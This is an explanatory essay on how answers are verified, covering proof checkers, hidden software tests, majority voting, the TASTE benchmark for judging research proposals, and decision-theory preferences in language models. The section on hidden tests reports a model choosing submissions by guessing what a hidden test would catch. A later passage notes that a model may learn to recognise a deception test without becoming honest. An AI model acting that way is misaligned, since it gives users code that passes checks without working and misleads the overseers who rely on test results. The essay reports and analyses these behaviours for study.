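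A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers becomes less trustworthy as the number of attempts grows. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. On the problem with a 5% success rate, about 84% of the answers that pass are right. But if the model can't solve a problem at all, the chance that at least one of 90 wrong answers passes is about 60% (1 − 0.99^90).

### Proofs and software tests

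Proof checkers come closest to never accepting a wrong answer. In Lean, a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A model can guess a step by loose analogy with another proof, and a bad guess wastes only the time it took.

Without such a check, a model would have almost no chance of getting a long proof right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released has 17 million lines. If a model got each line right with probability 99.9999% and nothing caught its mistakes, it would write a proof of that length without errors about once in 24 million tries.

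Lean also identifies the step that failed, which makes the search much shorter. Guessing four steps at once, each with a 10% chance of being right, takes 10,000 attempts on average. A model that can check each step before moving on needs about 40, if the steps that pass also lead towards the goal.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. The official Navier–Stokes problem, for example, has versions with and without an outside force acting on the fluid. A proof that a flow can break down under such a force doesn't show that it can break down without one, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement. Small conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For the natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so "a − b + b = a" is false when b is larger than a. People therefore still have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses,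 though these are far shorter than the proof.

Software tests are weaker verifiers because they try a program on only some of its possible inputs. A program that adds without carrying passes every test on prices that are multiples of ten. On random pairs of two-digit numbers, it has a 55% chance of passing one test and about a 0.25% chance of passing ten (0.55^10).

Developers can hide the tests so that a model can't write code just to satisfy them. The FrontierCode benchmark uses hidden tests to grade repairs to real software, and also checks the quality of the code (Digital Applied, 2026). On its harder subset, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%.

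Hiding the tests doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Deconstruct* (2026), a critical commentary on Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.8, quotes the company's finding that the model sometimes chose what to submit "based on a guess about what a hidden test would catch". The commentary objects to describing a statistical system in such human terms. But however the behavior is described, code selected to pass a test may not do what the user wanted.

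### Voting without a verifier

When no verifier exists, a common substitute is majority voting, which means sampling many answers and returning the most frequent one. The table compares majority voting with using a verifier on questions with two possible answers, assuming independent attempts and a perfect verifier.

| Attempts | Verifier, model right 40% of the time | Vote, model right 60% of the time | Vote, model right 40% of the time |
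|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60%, a vote among 101 attempts picks the wrong one 98% of the time. A verifier can select the right answer even if it appears only once.

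A model that is right 40% of the time can still benefit from voting if its errors are scattered. If the other 60% is split evenly among 12 wrong answers, each comes up only 5% of the time, and the right answer wins almost every large vote. Random slips tend to scatter this way, but a heuristic can repeat the same error, as when adding 38 and 56 without carrying gives 84 every time.

Polling several models helps only if they use different heuristics. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, 42 of 53 models chose walking on a single try, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Broad agreement among models trained on similar text is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

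### Judging research proposals

No program can check whether a research project is worth doing, and finding out by doing it may take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

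Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. The other 18 models scored within the margin of error of chance. Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%, which is how often scores from researchers outside the original discussion favoured the same proposal.

If 19 models had each guessed once on every pair, we would expect the best of them to score about 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill on its own. There is some evidence that it did more than guess, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time.

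Models that did well on other tasks did not always do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Part of the trouble is that the models focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. When both proposals answered the same prompt, 42% of the models' written justifications relied on this heuristic, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

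Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts. Given its overall score, this implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 points. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences led some to rely on other crude cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

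The test may be unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped filter them, so the remaining proposals already had whatever features it rates highly, and they may differ in quality mainly in ways that models are bad at detecting. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web.

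The human figure comes from clear cases that Baig and colleagues selected for agreement. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. On many of the discarded pairs, experts may have had no shared view for a model to match.

Most efforts to automate research avoid this problem because, as Baig and colleagues note, they focus on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Benchmarks of AI research also often use tasks that a program or a detailed rubric can grade.

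An agent with a measurable target doesn't need good judgement about which ideas to try. If one idea in 20 works, it can try 90 and keep the best. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify. The measure can still mislead. If a method lowers a model's score on a deception test, the model may only have learned to recognise the test, much as a valid proof may establish the wrong theorem.

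### When experts disagree about the rule

Experts in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, disagree about which rule is right. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes as follows. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only box B or take both. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put the million in box B if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

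Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. If q is the probability that box B is full, the payoffs are:

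box B alone: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever q is. Defenders of one-boxing reply that people who take one box end up rich. Both sides accept the same facts and calculate correctly, so checking the arithmetic can't settle the dispute.

Language models could face choices like this because many copies of one model may interact. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a game between two copies of the same model. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that earns an extra point whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if the copies are likely enough to choose alike. If they do so with probability r, whichever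 action they take, the expected score is 2r − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2r for defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 75%.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset that tests whether models understand these theories separately from which one they prefer. According to Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of each. The question with a correct answer asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The attitude question asks what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy.

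Models now understand the theories very well. On the questions that have a correct answer, Fable 5 scores 98%, compared with 40% for guessing. In the 2024 study that introduced the dataset, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, describes a near-perfect trend of the same kind in Anthropic's later results.

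But the models may not be following EDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box, because it says to choose as if you were setting the output of every copy of your decision procedure, including the one the predictor used. One of the dataset's creators commented on the review that EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions. When asked directly which theory they preferred, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples.

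Another standard problem, the Smoking Lesion, may not separate the two. In it, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. FDT and CDT recommend smoking if you enjoy it, while on a simple reading EDT recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the gene. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that leading models of early 2026 took one box and smoked, which fits FDT. But defenders of EDT argue that EDT also permits smoking in realistic versions of the problem, since someone who already notices the desire learns nothing more about the gene by acting on it.

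Models choose one-boxing more often as they understand Newcomb's problem better. This could be because one-boxing is correct, but the models could also be converging because they learned from similar text or had similar later training, as with the models that agreed on walking to the car wash.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more* shows that training can change a model's leaning without giving it a better argument. The researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play the game between copies and rewarded each attempt by its average score against the others in its group. In a group of 16 with eight cooperators, a cooperator averages −0.07 points and a defector 1.07. Reinforcement learning therefore favours defection, even though everyone would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated.

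Training Kimi for 70 steps with a reward that never mentioned philosophy made it 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT was the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed the other way. The researchers designed the setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training.

### What could decide instead

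A developer could write down principles and train the model to follow them, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. People can read and criticise such principles before a difficult case arises, and the same text applies to every case. But general principles often don't settle the dispute. Defenders of CDT and EDT would both accept "choose the action with the best expected outcome", but they disagree about how to calculate the expected outcome. A more specific rule, such as "take one box", would settle their dispute, but its author would first need a reason for choosing it.

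Applying a general principle also takes judgement, so the model's heuristics can return at that stage. Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI, makes a political version of this objection. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes his warning that Claude's constitution may give the model "a huge amount of authority" to make complex ethical decisions. But a model without written principles would still have to make some of these decisions, and its developer would be less able to predict how it would make them.

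A model's coherence can be tested without an answer key. Cooper and colleagues include such a test in their index, with 567 checked constraints on a model's beliefs and preferences about conceptual questions. Violations, like inconsistent forecasts, can reveal judgements that depend on wording or question order.

After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a copy was irrational. But when asked another question about the same game, it denied in all 20 samples that LessWrong, an online forum whose users generally favour cooperating, recommended irrational behaviour. These answers are hard to reconcile, so at least one probably needs to change, but coherence doesn't determine which. Kimi could become consistent by accepting cooperation everywhere or by rejecting it everywhere, just as an agent that always follows CDT and one that always follows EDT can both be coherent.

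Philosophers often revise general rules and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Both can serve as evidence, and any of them can be revised. But people who start with different judgements may settle on different theories, and a model's starting judgements depend on its training.

Human judgement is the remaining option, and people can sometimes evaluate an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. Emery Cooper and colleagues used this idea in a dataset of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. A model therefore benefits from recognising a bad argument for a view the experts accept. However, Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model could also score well by learning Cooper's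 mistakes. Several other experts independently rated some of the arguments, and they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people.

Discussion can improve human judgement, but the evidence from TASTE is mixed. When researchers were strongly confident in a judgement, their agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%, which conformity within a pair can't explain. But across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion seems to have made strong confidence a better guide without increasing agreement overall, though the strong-confidence figures come from only 65 to 76 comparisons.

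Relying on people also requires deciding whose judgement to use. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, while surveys of academic philosophers have found more two-boxers than one-boxers. A model that followed the majority would answer differently depending on which group its developer asked.
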